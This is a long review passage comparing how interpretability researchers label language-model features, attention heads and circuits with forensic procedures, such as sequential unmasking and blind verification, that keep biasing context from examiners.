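In a single sentence at *α* = 0.7, a random token usually gets about 0.6 of the attention and the recipient only 0.26. But the random token changes from sentence to sentence while the recipient's share stays the same, so a labeler that compares ten sentences can still find the pattern without knowing the paper. At *α* = 0.9 the pattern is much fainter, so a competent labeler with no memory of the circuit could produce roughly the curve that Haklay and colleagues observed.

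Memory could also produce this result. If Claude partly remembered the six published roles, it could pick the right one from a weak signal and would start to fail only when the signal had nearly gone. Expectation could help even without memory. Shuffling the list of words that a head favors moves much of the weight from the name to some arbitrary word, and a labeler that expects a name will dismiss the arbitrary word as noise. That would be correct in this experiment, but the FBI examiners in the Mayfield case were wrong to dismiss what did not fit.

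Haklay and colleagues conclude only that memory cannot fully explain the results. Researchers could repeat the noise test on the box task, where Claude doesn't recall the paper, to see whether accuracy holds up as well there. They could also leave the evidence intact and give the head a false number. A labeler that reads the evidence would write the same label, while one that relies on memory would shift toward the role published for the head with that number.

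### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

The people who read BERT's sentences found patterns along random directions at least as often as in neurons. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test that used a language model as the labeler and entire random networks as the comparison. The researchers trained SAEs on Pythia models, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random parameters. One version was the model before training. In others, random numbers with the same average and spread replaced the trained parameters. The researchers drew 100 features from each SAE, and Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote the labels and scored them.

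The scorer reads a label and an excerpt in which some tokens are marked, and judges whether those tokens activate the feature. The score is the probability that it rates a correctly marked excerpt above a wrongly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the scores from the trained and random networks overlapped. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest models. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier study, in which, as Heap and colleagues note, automated scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

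A control experiment is evidence against the idea that the machine labeler finds patterns everywhere. The researchers replaced each of the trained model's input tokens with fresh random noise, so the same word never produced the same input twice. Labels for features from this control scored near chance, so the scorer could reject labels when there was no pattern to find.

The random networks, by contrast, did contain patterns. A network with random parameters still passes on information about which token it received, and many of its features respond to one word, such as "papers" or "tasks". A label that names the word correctly predicts the feature's activations, so its high score is valid, but the score is not evidence that the network learned anything.

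Some labels were broader than the single word that activated the feature. In one random network, a feature was active on "Stark" in the names Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, but its label described nouns for individuals or entities that possess or have authority over something. Another was active on "small", and its label covered adjectives of size in general. The labeler may have seen excerpts beyond the printed examples, and these may have suggested the broader wording, but a random network has no concept of authority. In the same way, a feature that responds only to the word "lying" could be labeled "deception" and keep a good score as long as the test excerpts contained few examples of deception without that word.

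Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random networks. Among the features they plotted for the largest model, only the trained network had features that both responded to many different tokens and had high-scoring labels. A high score is better evidence that the network learned something when the feature responds to many different tokens than when it detects a single word.

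The score is also a poor guide to the autoencoder's quality. Heap and colleagues trained a deliberately limited autoencoder on the billion-parameter model, with four active features per token and a dictionary only twice the width of the activations, instead of their usual 64 times. It reconstructed the activations much less accurately than the full-sized autoencoders, but its labels scored about as well.

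They tested only one family of models, with one dataset and one labeling model, and they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. Their claim is about averages, and an average over 100 features can hide the few abstract ones that would matter in a safety report. They recommend that researchers routinely report the score for a random network alongside the score for the trained one.

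### An agent told to ignore its own hypotheses

An agent that runs experiments can look for evidence against its own label, which a single-pass labeler cannot do. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built to find which visual attributes an image classifier relies on, such as whether it recognizes teachers by their classrooms. The agent proposes hypotheses and tests them by generating and editing images. Once it reaches a conclusion, a separate language model describes ten images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. If the classifier's scores do not separate the two sets well enough, the agent starts another round, up to a limit of ten. In one run, it concluded that a teddy bear detector favored educational settings, but revised this hypothesis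 after seeing that images of children interacting with the bear scored highest.

Li and colleagues included two safeguards against bias from the agent's expectations. After each experiment, they prompt the agent to summarize what the high-scoring images have in common, in a description "not influenced by previous hypotheses". The agent can also call a tool that describes images without access to the agent's list of hypotheses.

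The first safeguard asks the agent to disregard something it can still read. The examiners in the Madrid experiment received much the same instruction about the background story, and four of the five changed their verdicts. The second safeguard does blind the describing model to the hypothesis, though perhaps not completely. The example in the tool's documentation uses the prompt that generated each image as its title, and if the describing model sees that title, it may be able to guess the hypothesis. Li and colleagues did not test the safeguards separately, so their results don't show whether either one has any effect.

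They did measure the whole cycle of testing and revision. The agent's conclusions predicted the classifier's scores better from round to round, but the agent was trying to improve a very similar measure. When a language model compared the conclusions with the true answers, it chose the agent's over those of three rival methods only about 60 percent of the time, even for classifiers that relied strongly on the attribute. A rate of 50 percent would mean the agent had no advantage.

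Part of their benchmark, a set of 130 artificial classifiers each built to rely on a known attribute, comes close to testing the effect of expectation. Some classifiers follow a stereotype, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when a woman wears the apron, and others reverse it. The agent did worse on the reversed ones. Li and colleagues think this is probably because the underlying language model's prior beliefs narrow the hypotheses it considers and introduce confirmation bias. Their image generator could also explain some or all of the gap. When the agent asks for a person wearing a tie, the generator almost always produces a man, so the agent may struggle to obtain images that would reveal a preference for women.

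Every classifier in the benchmark had an attribute to find, and the prompt told the agent to find one. Because the benchmark contains no foils, the results give a hit rate but no false-alarm rate.

The agent also tended to stop too soon. Five more classifiers required two attributes at once, and the agent identified both attributes for four of them. Another five responded to either of two attributes, and the agent identified both for only one. Li and colleagues suspect that it stopped searching after finding the first.

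### Validation as the weak step

Khan and colleagues tested agents on a benchmark of 84 small networks built to carry out short programs. The networks contain 163 components whose roles are known from the program code. They left out indirect object identification because agents might remember it. Their own agent observes a component, proposes a hypothesis, plans an intervention to test it, writes and runs the code, and decides whether the result supports the hypothesis. An ambiguous result is supposed to count as a refutation. The agent sees the benchmark's five role categories only after it has finished with its hypotheses, so that the categories would not constrain its reasoning.

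They ran the agent with four different language models.

| Model | Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | Code that ran without error | Correct role category | Quality of role description (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.71 | 52% | 74% | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.24 | 93% | 79% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.41 | 80% | 76% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.71 | 62% | 67% | 0.25 |

Two people rated the test plans for 17 components without knowing which model had written them. For the same components, the hypotheses from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini nearly always followed from the agent's observations, with an average rating of 1.94 out of 2, but the plans did not always test the whole hypothesis. For example, one hypothesis was that a component detected spam by combining information from earlier words, but the plan never tested whether the component combined that information. Such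 a plan can succeed even if half the hypothesis is false, much as the label "lying" can pass a test against random web text. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run.

The role categories make the agents look better than they were, because three of the five apply only to MLPs (the blocks of ordinary neurons in each layer) and the other two only to attention heads. A labeler that saw only each component's name and chose the most common category for its type would label 104 of the 163 components correctly (64 percent), almost as many as Qwen did with experiments.

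Khan and colleagues also ran the agent without its validation step. Accuracy in describing the network's overall task fell from 83 to 69 percent with Gemini and from 75 to 65 percent with Claude, but by only three points with GPT-5.4 and one with Qwen. Validation helped, but the agent achieved most of its accuracy with its first hypothesis. The validation tests would have been the main protection against a wrong hypothesis suggested by the prompt, but many of the test plans were too weak for that. If the agent failed to confirm any of its three permitted hypotheses, it kept the last one as a tentative explanation, so the component still received a description.

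Without a prescribed procedure, an agent may not test its ideas at all. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, the same materials for 31 of the circuits. The agent intervened on the network in 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and in the other four inferred the task from sample inputs and outputs without loading the network. A reader could not have told from its task descriptions alone which ones were based on experiments. The descriptions were correct 77 percent of the time, the same rate as those from the structured agent running on the same model.

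Under its final prompt, the structured agent must also give priority to the sample inputs and outputs if they conflict with the mechanisms it has found in the circuit. This makes sense for getting the task right, since the samples show what the network does. But a conflict is also a sign that one of the component labels is wrong, and the prompt does not require the agent to correct it.

Performance on the benchmark did not carry over reliably to an ordinary language model. Gemini wrote the best descriptions on the benchmark, but human raters judged only one of its descriptions correct for a circuit of ten components that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B. They judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct and six of GPT-5.4's. Gemini's descriptions often claimed that a component helped to produce the answer because its output was related to the answer, but interventions showed that some of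 these components made little difference to the answer.

### Changing only the hypothesis

None of these experiments isolates the effect of suggesting a hypothesis to the labeler. The noise test changed the evidence, the random networks changed the source of the features, and Khan and colleagues removed whole stages of the agent's work. A direct test would give one labeling model the same excerpts with three prompts: one with no hypothesis, one with a true hypothesis, and one with a false hypothesis. For features with a known meaning, researchers could count how often the false hypothesis turns a correct label into a wrong one.

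The researchers would have to run each prompt several times, because a language model can label the same input differently each time, and Haklay and colleagues found substantial variation between runs. Labeling 1,000 features with three prompts, each run ten times, would cost only about $6 at Paulo and colleagues' estimate of $200 per million features.

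## Published labels examined again

Anyone with access to a model can retest its published labels by running new text through it. A label that fails is wrong or too simple, but the failure alone does not show why. The labeler may have expected a certain answer, seen too few examples, or lacked the skill to spot the pattern.

### Attention heads that do not fit their labels

Haklay and colleagues found two such failures when their labeling agent disagreed with published descriptions of circuits. (An agent that had memorized those descriptions might have repeated them.) One concerned attention head 2.6 (layer 2, head 6) of the small model Pythia-160M. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues had labeled it a "previous-token" head in the circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John. Such a head attends to the token just before the current one and copies information from it. For example, it copies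 information from the first "John" to "went", the next word.

The agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern, so Haklay and colleagues ran 150 examples of general text through the model. The previous token received the most attention in 42 percent of them, though with a sample of this size the true share could be anywhere from 34 to 50 percent. A head attending at random would come close to that share only in very short passages, so the label describes a real tendency. But anyone who used it to predict where the head attends most would be wrong more often than right. The new test was also broader than the original claim, which concerned a single task.

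Expectation may have influenced the labels in the Pythia circuit. Five of its seven group names, including "previous-token heads", also appear in the older GPT-2 circuit for the same task, so anyone familiar with the earlier work knew which roles to look for. But the two models may well solve the task in similar ways, in which case most of the shared names would be right.

The other failure involved 40 heads that Prakash and colleagues had labeled "value fetcher" heads in 2024, in a larger model, LLaMA-7B. In the task about objects in boxes, these heads supposedly find the object in the box the prompt asks about and pass it on as the answer. Haklay and colleagues tested each head on 500 examples, measuring how often it attended most to the correct object, how often its output favored a wrong object from the prompt, and how often the correct answer became more likely when they replaced the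 head's output with its output from another prompt. The results varied within the group, as four of the heads illustrate.

| Head | Attended most to the correct object | Output favored a wrong object | Replacement made the correct answer more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| 18.3 | 89% | 2% | 4% |
| 24.5 | 17% | 66% | 18% |
| 14.13 | 2% | 0% | 11% |

Only 12 of the 40 heads attended most to the correct object in more than half of the examples. Six heads did so in 17 percent of examples or fewer, while random choice among the seven objects in the sample prompt that Haklay and colleagues print would be correct about 14 percent of the time. The replacement test was more favorable to the label. Replacing a head's output made the correct answer more likely in at most 18 percent of examples, so no head regularly made the correct answer less likely, but a head with no effect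 would also pass this test.

The heads may be grouped well even though the group's name fits them poorly. In Haklay and colleagues' weight-swapping test, the published groups for this circuit scored 0.17, compared with −0.24 for random groups and an average of −0.13 for the agent's groups. Heads in the same published group therefore seem more interchangeable with each other than with heads from other groups. The simplest explanation for the name's poor fit is that one phrase had to cover 40 heads. The researchers may also have chosen the phrase partly because they expected to find heads that fetch the object, which a model must do somehow to answer questions about boxes.

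Researchers' expectations can influence labels even more in an attribution graph, a map of which features contributed to one particular output. Researchers name the features in the graph and combine related ones into groups to produce a diagram with a few steps. They know the prompt and the expected answer while they do this. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the country that uses the yen, and one feature is active on Japanese surnames, sushi menus and the word "Kyoto". A researcher who expects the model to represent Japan before it answers "Tokyo" will probably label the feature "Japan" and place it in the middle of the diagram. Someone who saw only the excerpts that activate the feature might label it "Japanese words in English text", which would leave the diagram without its middle step.

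The prompt is legitimate evidence of what the feature does in this case. But the diagram is supposed to show that there is a middle step, and the researcher chose the label partly by assuming there is one. The researcher must also decide whether a feature for Asian currencies belongs in the same group, which can't be determined from the excerpts.

### Coffee and coffins

Labels for SAE features have failed in plainer ways. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested features of Llama 3.1 8B from Neuronpedia, a public catalog in which language models write the labels. A layer 29 feature labeled "references to coffee" responds to the token "coff", and therefore to "coffin" as well as "coffee shop". In a steering test, the researchers gave the model the start of a sentence in which five people at a funeral lower something. The model normally continued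 with "coffin", but with the feature suppressed, the model used other words, such as "casket".

A labeler could easily make this mistake without expecting anything. Suppose that 95 of every 100 words beginning with "coff" in the dataset are "coffee". Ten excerpts drawn at random from the feature's activations would then all be about coffee

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or 60 percent of the time, and "references to coffee" would be the natural label. Even a labeler who saw one coffin among nine coffees might dismiss it as noise.

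Ronge and colleagues found several other labels that did not match what activated the feature:

- A feature labeled as the word "Morocco" and related concepts was also active on "morsel" and "morals".
- Another, supposedly about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, responded just as readily to the exposure setting on a camera.
- A feature labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was not active on the word "coffee" alone, but was active after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison.
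- One whose label mentions climate change was active on 97 percent of all tokens.

They also tested whether labels can tell similar features apart. Layer 18 has five features with labels about coffee, cafés or drinks. For each, they chose ten terms that fitted its label especially well, such as "Pinot Noir" for the feature about wine and coffee. If the labels were precise, each feature should have responded more strongly to its own terms than the other four did. By their scaled measure, this happened for two of the five sets of terms, when chance would give one.

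Contextual bias is unlikely to have caused these errors. An automatic pipeline labeled the features in bulk, and no information about a project seems likely to have favored "coffee" over "coffins." Confirmation bias remains possible, because a language model might have chosen "coffee" after the first excerpt and interpreted the rest to fit, but giving it too few examples would produce the same label.

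These failures cannot be used to estimate an error rate, because Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. They also found labels that held up well, including one for expressions of regret and mourning. They argue that a method meant for safety-critical work should not have failures this easy to find. That argument is reasonable, and it does not depend on how common the failures are.

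### Text written to fit the label

A more systematic test is to have a language model write new text that should activate the feature according to its label, then run that text through the original model to see whether it does. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, applied this test to Neuronpedia-style labels written by GPT-5. They drew ten features at random from each of four layers in three models. The success rate for a layer ranged from 9 to 75 percent, and the average across all 120 features was 30 percent.

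The same labels scored between 0.52 and 0.70 at predicting activations on existing text. One of them shows how a label can do better at prediction than at producing new text. It described a feature as responding to English negative contractions with "n't", but the feature was active on "can't" and not on "won't" or "don't". This label would correctly separate excerpts containing "can't" from most random text, so its mistake shows up only when someone tests a contraction like "won't".

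*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) reported further failures. A feature of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, had a label about web development and programming instructions. A sentence written to fit this label, about wrapping a button in an HTML template, did not activate the feature at all. The paper's own labeling model instead named the programming language Dart and several of its components. Text written from that label activated the feature at 136, while the highest value in Neuronpedia's records was 81.

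GPT-5 labeled another feature, in Llama 3.1 8B, as representing third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". The feature did not activate on a sentence about an analyst who checks figures and signs a report, but it did activate on a list of invented film titles such as "She Hates Paris". He et al. treat the original label as spurious, but it may just be much too broad, since "hates" is a third-person singular verb ending in "-s".

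Their results suggest that lack of skill explains many bad labels. Neuronpedia's default labels, written by the older model GPT-4o-mini, succeeded 16 to 38 percent of the time, depending on the model and layer. Labels from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 19 to 56 percent of the time. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, switching to a stronger labeler raised the rate from 21 to about 40 percent, although nobody had a new reason to hope for a particular answer. Expectation is at most a possible cause of the remaining failures.

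Both groups were comparing published labels with their own systems' labels, so they had an interest in showing where the published ones fail. The test also favors narrow labels. He and colleagues trained their labeler to prefer labels whose text activates the feature strongly, which penalizes labels that are too broad but hardly affects those that are too narrow. If the feature for "Hates" is also active on angry letters, a label about film titles will still pass. Similarly, questions about the meaning of songs would have activated neuron 221 in BERT without revealing its other patterns.

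### A disclaimer that became another voice

Steering can show that a label is a poor guide to what a feature does, as it did for the feature labeled "unsafe and risky code". *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) examines a feature of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. The feature was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because the replies that most strongly activated it typically opened with phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If the label also describes the feature's effect, subtracting the feature's direction should remove disclaimers and adding it should not. The researchers asked the model eight questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient, and collected 96 replies at each of five steering strengths.

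| Steering strength | Replies with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| −1000 | 3% |
| −500 | 73% |
| 0 | 88% |
| +500 | 34% |
| +1000 | 0% |

Disclaimers became rarer in both directions. At +500 the model often sounded like a contemplative philosopher, and in one reply it described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection".

Steering also damaged much of this text. Only 12 of the 96 replies at +500 passed a check for varied vocabulary and unrepeated phrases, compared with 89 without steering. A common test for broken text missed the problem because it detects one word repeated many times in a row, not repeated phrases. But damage alone would not explain why words typical of introspection rose from 0.6 to 15 per 100 words.

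The new text was much cleaner in Gemma-2-2B, where Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a feature with a similar label. When they subtracted a moderate amount of its direction, all 36 replies used the plural voice ("we"), up from 6 percent, and 89 percent of them passed the check. They regard this as their clearest case of one feature with two voices. It is a weaker case against the label, though, because disclaimers fell from 97 to 61 percent, as the label would lead us to expect when the feature is subtracted. Most replies still combined the plural voice with a disclaimer.

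Testing features one at a time can also miss their combined effects. In Qwen, the researchers subtracted the disclaimer feature along with two others, labeled as philosophy of mind and as wonder. None of these labels would lead a reader to expect an effect on recipes, and subtracting any one of the features at a strength of 500 left cooking instructions intact. But when the researchers subtracted all three at that strength, the model produced recipes such as "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY", with invented codes in place of quantities. Such codes appeared in 7 of 72 replies, but in none of 360 when the researchers subtracted five other sets of three features with the same combined strength.

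### Blind labelers with different samples

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also had Claude Opus 4.7 relabel the Qwen disclaimer feature without telling it which set of samples it was reading. In two runs, it read the four unsteered replies that had activated the feature most. It labeled the feature "introspective self-reflection on personal thoughts, growth, and purpose" in one run and gave nearly the same label in the other. In two other runs, it read twelve replies generated with steering at +500, and both times it wrote "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic".

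All four runs were blind and used the same instructions. Each label fairly describes the replies behind it, and the labels differ because the replies do. The unsteered replies all answered introspective questions, while half of the prompts for the steered replies asked for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine or instructions for changing a tire. A labeler who saw only introspective answers could not discover that the same voice also appears in a recipe.

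Blinding does not add any examples. If someone has chosen the examples too narrowly, a blind labeler will carefully describe a narrow set.

The prompts and the steering strength both differed, so the comparison does not show how much the steering itself changed the labels. Using the same prompts at both strengths would have been cleaner.

Neither run on the unsteered replies produced the label "AI self-disclaimer", although half of those replies opened with a disclaimer. The study was about how models answer introspective questions, and an interest in that subject could make disclaimers more noticeable, so expectation may have led to the original label. But both blind runs used the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence of what other labelers would write. Ordinary differences between labelers could explain the change just as well.

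### The direction of the mistakes

If expectation caused many wrong labels, the mistakes should lean toward what labelers hoped or feared to find, but the mistakes about features mostly do not. Labelers had no obvious reason to want a feature to represent coffee rather than coffins, or web development rather than Dart. The circuit labels are more suspect, because researchers who describe a circuit usually hope its parts have tidy roles.

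A safety team could check its own labels for such a bias, but the result would depend on how it chose which labels to check. Suppose it rechecks every feature labeled "deception" and finds that a third of the labels are wrong. All of these errors lean toward deception, but only because the team chose features with that label. The check would miss any feature that tracks deception but has an innocent label. The team would have to draw features without looking at their labels, then compare the false "deception" labels with the deception features that labelers missed. If 5 percent of features track deception, a random sample of 400 would contain only about 20 of them.

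No recheck described here was designed for that comparison. Han and colleagues drew their features at random, but they measured whether labels worked, not which way they erred. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 features for further changes of voice, using a rule they had fixed in advance. The rule flagged one feature, whose steered text turned out to be broken, and missed the disclaimer feature, so they give no estimate of how common such changes are. None of these researchers tested the features labeled as concealment and strategic manipulation in the Mythos Preview card, where a bias toward misconduct labels would matter most.

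## How forensic laboratories keep context from examiners

Retesting a label rarely shows what misled the labeler, and forensic scientists have the same problem when they review old cases. Since 2008, some have proposed controlling what an examiner knows while she makes a judgment, either by withholding information altogether or by releasing it in a fixed order.

### Interpreting the sample before seeing the suspect's profile

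A DNA test shows which variants, or alleles, a sample contains at a series of locations in the genome. One person has at most two alleles at each location, but a mixture from two people can have four, some of them faint, and the analyst has to decide which faint ones are real. Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, a letter signed by 11 scientists and legal scholars, objected that analysts commonly knew the suspect's profile when they made such decisions. They proposed a fixed order of work:

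1. The analyst interprets the evidence sample alone. She lists its alleles, estimates how many people contributed, and judges how likely it is that the test missed something. She writes down which alleles would include or exclude a person as a contributor.
2. She sees the profile of anyone whose DNA she expects to find, such as the victim of a sexual assault. She works out what this person's DNA leaves unexplained and updates her record.
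3. She calculates how common people who fit the remaining alleles are in the population.
4. She sees the suspect's profile and checks it against what she has written.

The reason for doing the calculation before seeing the suspect's profile is clearest with some invented numbers. At one location the sample has alleles 12, 14 and 15, and a faint 17 that may be an artifact of the test. The victim has 12 and 15, and the analyst assumes one other contributor and no missed alleles. If the 17 is real, the other person has 14 and 17. If it is an artifact, the other person has either two copies of 14, or a 14 and one of the victim's alleles. Let each allele have a frequency of 10 percent. The share of people who fit is

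17 accepted as real: 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2%

17 left open: 0.1² + 3 × (2 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 7%

An analyst who can't tell whether the faint 17 allele is real should report 7 percent. If she already knows that the suspect has 14 and 17, the allele may look more convincing and she may report 2 percent. The suspect fits either way, but the lower figure makes the evidence against him seem three and a half times as strong.

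Krane and colleagues argued that the procedure was clearly feasible because analysts already interpreted samples this way when police had no suspect and later found one by searching a database.

### Limiting later changes

The 2008 procedure let an analyst freely revise her first reading after seeing the suspect's profile if she documented the changes. Dror, Thompson, Meissner and colleagues (2015), in *Letter to the Editor—Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too loose, since documentation makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. A complete ban on revisions would be too strict, because seeing a known sample can also help an examiner notice a real oversight. They called their compromise linear sequential unmasking because it requires the examiner to reason from the evidence to the suspect and limits reasoning from the suspect back to the evidence.

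A laboratory could limit how much of her first analysis an examiner may change, or let her add to it but not delete anything. Dror and colleagues developed a third option in more detail. The examiner records how confident she is in each part of her reading, perhaps with green for certain, yellow for less certain and red for questionable. She can later revise a questionable judgment fairly easily, but the laboratory might forbid changes to judgments she marked as certain, or require a blind review by another examiner. If she is unsure about much of the print, several examiners can assess it independently and agree on a reading before anyone sees the known print.

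These rules would have had different effects in the Mayfield case. The FBI examiner changed five of the seven points he had recorded, so almost any cap on changes would have stopped him. Letting him only add points would have preserved his first readings, four of which were right where his revisions were wrong. But it would not have kept him from adding points he imagined later, and at least eight of the 15 points on his final chart were new. The effect of the confidence rule would have depended on how sure he was at the start, which nobody recorded.

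### Work with no comparison sample

Both procedures assume that there is a known sample to hold back. A pathologist who has to determine how someone died has no such sample, and neither does an investigator at a crime scene. Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, therefore extended the method to all forensic decisions. The examiner still begins with the evidence itself. Three properties then determine the order in which she receives everything else, and CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), a summary from an American research center for forensic statistics, defines them:

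- Biasing power is how strongly the information might dispose an analyst toward a particular conclusion.
- Objectivity is the extent to which different analysts would take the information to mean the same thing.
- Relevance is how essential the information is to the task.

Examiners start with information that is objective, relevant and has little power to bias them. *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, a paper on the order of evidence, gives the example of a pathologist, who should start by examining the body.

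The expanded version matters for labeling because a labeler is in much the same position as the pathologist. She has excerpts that activate a feature, but no known "lying" feature to compare it with. Under the 2008 and 2015 procedures she would read the excerpts first, but those procedures don't cover what to do with a steering result, a circuit diagram or a colleague's suspicion. Under the expanded version she can rank all of these by biasing power, objectivity and relevance. The older procedures fit better when a team starts with a concept and searches for a matching feature, because the word "deception" then serves as the reference for comparison, much as a suspect's print does.

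### Case managers and a worksheet

Someone has to read case information to decide who else should see it. Krane and colleagues suggested giving this job to a case manager, a qualified person who knows the case, decides what to test and how, and can supervise the laboratory work until there is a DNA profile to interpret. The analyst who interprets the profile receives only the information she needs to do so. Krane and colleagues also suggested an information firewall, so that the manager would be less likely to accidentally reveal other information to her.

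*A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) presents a worksheet for these choices. The user names a piece of information and its source, then rates its biasing power, subjectivity and irrelevance from 1 to 5. A high rating means the examiner should see the information late or never. The user also explains the ratings and describes how to limit any harm. In the entry below, a second examiner is about to verify a colleague's conclusion. The ratings and reasons come from the paper, and the rest is invented.

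| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Information | The first examiner's conclusion that the prints match |
| Source | Notes in the case file |
| Biasing power | 4, because examiners tend to be influenced by a colleague's opinion |
| Subjectivity | 3, but this depends on the quality of the prints and the verifier's view of the colleague |
| Irrelevance | 5, because the verifier is supposed to reach an independent conclusion |
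| Strategy | Remove the notes and have the second examiner work blind |

Some information requires a more complicated plan because the examiner needs part of it. A fingerprint examiner needs the candidates from a database search, but the computer's ranking of them can influence her. In their worksheet for the Mayfield case, Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that someone else run the search and shuffle the candidates. The examiner would see the rankings and similarity scores only after recording her first analysis, and would have to justify any change she made. This would have hidden Mayfield's rank during the first analysis, but the examiner would still have seen how closely his print resembled the latent print.

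The ratings are judgments rather than measurements, though experiments informed them, and the worksheet's designers give no formula for combining them. Laboratories can set cut-off values above which nobody may pass information to an examiner, but the designers don't specify the values. The comparison of a crime-scene sample with a suspect's sample gets a 4 for biasing power, the same as a colleague's opinion. A cut-off based on biasing power alone that excluded the opinion would therefore also exclude the comparison, which the examiner needs to do her job.

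The designers intend the worksheet mainly for case managers and intake staff, but they also recommend it to analysts. Analysts who fill it in have to read the information they are rating, so an analyst who gives a suspect's confession a 5 for irrelevance already knows about the confession.

### Second examiners, line-ups and hidden tests

In blind verification, the second examiner receives the prints without the first examiner's conclusion or notes. The procedure fails if the laboratory verifies only matches, because the second examiner can then infer the first examiner's conclusion from the request. The laboratory has to send some exclusions and inconclusive comparisons for verification as well.

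An evidence line-up replaces the single known print with several, one from the suspect and the others from people who could not have left the latent print. These other prints are foils, like the random sentences shown to the BERT annotators. Suppose the suspect is innocent, but the examiner is convinced that something must match. If she saw only the suspect's print, she would declare a match every time. With a line-up of six she would have to guess, and would pick the suspect's print one time in six. The other five times she would pick a foil, and the laboratory would know that she had made a mistake.

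A line-up works only if the foils resemble the latent print. Randomly chosen foils would probably not have prevented Mayfield's misidentification, because the database search had picked out his print for its unusual similarity. A line-up also takes longer, since the examiner makes six comparisons instead of one.

Blind proficiency tests measure errors in ordinary work. A quality manager invents a case with a known answer and submits it through the usual channels, so the examiner believes it is real. Examiners who know they are being tested may take more care than usual. The Madrid experiment similarly presented its test as real casework. The Houston Forensic Science Center in Texas has routinely run blind tests as part of its quality control.

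A laboratory needs many such tests to learn much about rare errors. If its true rate of false matches were 1 percent, the probability of seeing none in 300 tests of non-matching prints would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so even 300 flawless results would only just rule out a rate of 1 percent. Comparing two procedures takes more. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, a laboratory would need about 4,700 tests under each procedure.

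### Evidence that the procedures reduce bias

The lack of such evidence was the first objection to sequential unmasking. Jeffrey Wells, a biologist, replied to the 2008 letter that nobody knew how often DNA analysts were biased, and that laboratories adopting the proposal would not know whether it had done any good. Krane and colleagues answered that studies had found bias in other kinds of forensic work, and that it would take a leap of faith to assume DNA analysts were immune. Brent Ostrum, another commentator, pointed out that several of these studies had tested only students. Even perfect studies showing that context biases examiners would not have shown whether sequential unmasking helped.

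Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, tested directly whether the order of information matters. They gave 308 people, most with no experience of assessing offenders, an invented case of a man imprisoned for raping a colleague. Participants scored his risk of reoffending on a short standard scale. They then learned the correct result, which was below average, and said how closely their final assessment would follow it. One group saw no irrelevant information about the case, a second saw it before using the scale, and a third saw it after using the scale but before making the final assessment.

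Irrelevant information biased the final assessments. The data were about 23 times as probable if the information had this effect as if it had none. But the group that received the information late was no less biased than the group that received it early. The data favored no benefit from the delay over some benefit by about 6 to 1.

A second experiment, reported in the preprint *Blind to the Truth?*, had a similar result. The 467 participants rated a victim's statement on four criteria and then judged its overall credibility. They received contextual information before the ratings, after them, or never. Context did not affect the ratings, but it strongly biased the final judgment, and receiving it after the ratings did not reduce that bias.

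Order also made little difference in *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, the study of deaths from a single gunshot wound. Participants who first reached a conclusion from the autopsy changed it to fit the context they received later. This is weaker evidence against controlling the order of information, because the circumstances of a shooting are legitimately relevant to whether it was a suicide, so some of those changes may have been improvements.

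Kukucka, one of the designers of the expanded version, and Quigley-McBride criticized the risk assessment trial. Oberlader and Verschuere summarize the criticisms in their reply, *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025). The main criticism is that examiners should never receive irrelevant information, so a trial that only delays it does not follow the method. Oberlader and Verschuere answer that psychologists who assess offenders have little guidance on which information to use, and that German law requires them to assess each case individually. They accept that real assessors do not learn the correct score partway through, a step they included in the trial so that everyone would start from the same result. They also accept that they tested only the order of information, not other parts of the method such as documenting changes.

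Both sides have a point, because the trials measured a judgment that participants made after seeing everything. The results suggest that an early blind reading may not protect a laboratory that reports such a judgment. They are much weaker evidence about a laboratory that records the early reading and reports it unchanged. The participants were also doing psychological assessments, and most of those in the risk trial were laypeople, so the results may not apply to fingerprint experts.

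The justification for withholding all context is more obvious, because information that never reaches an examiner cannot bias her. Studies need to test whether the information reaches her anyway, and whether she makes other mistakes without it.

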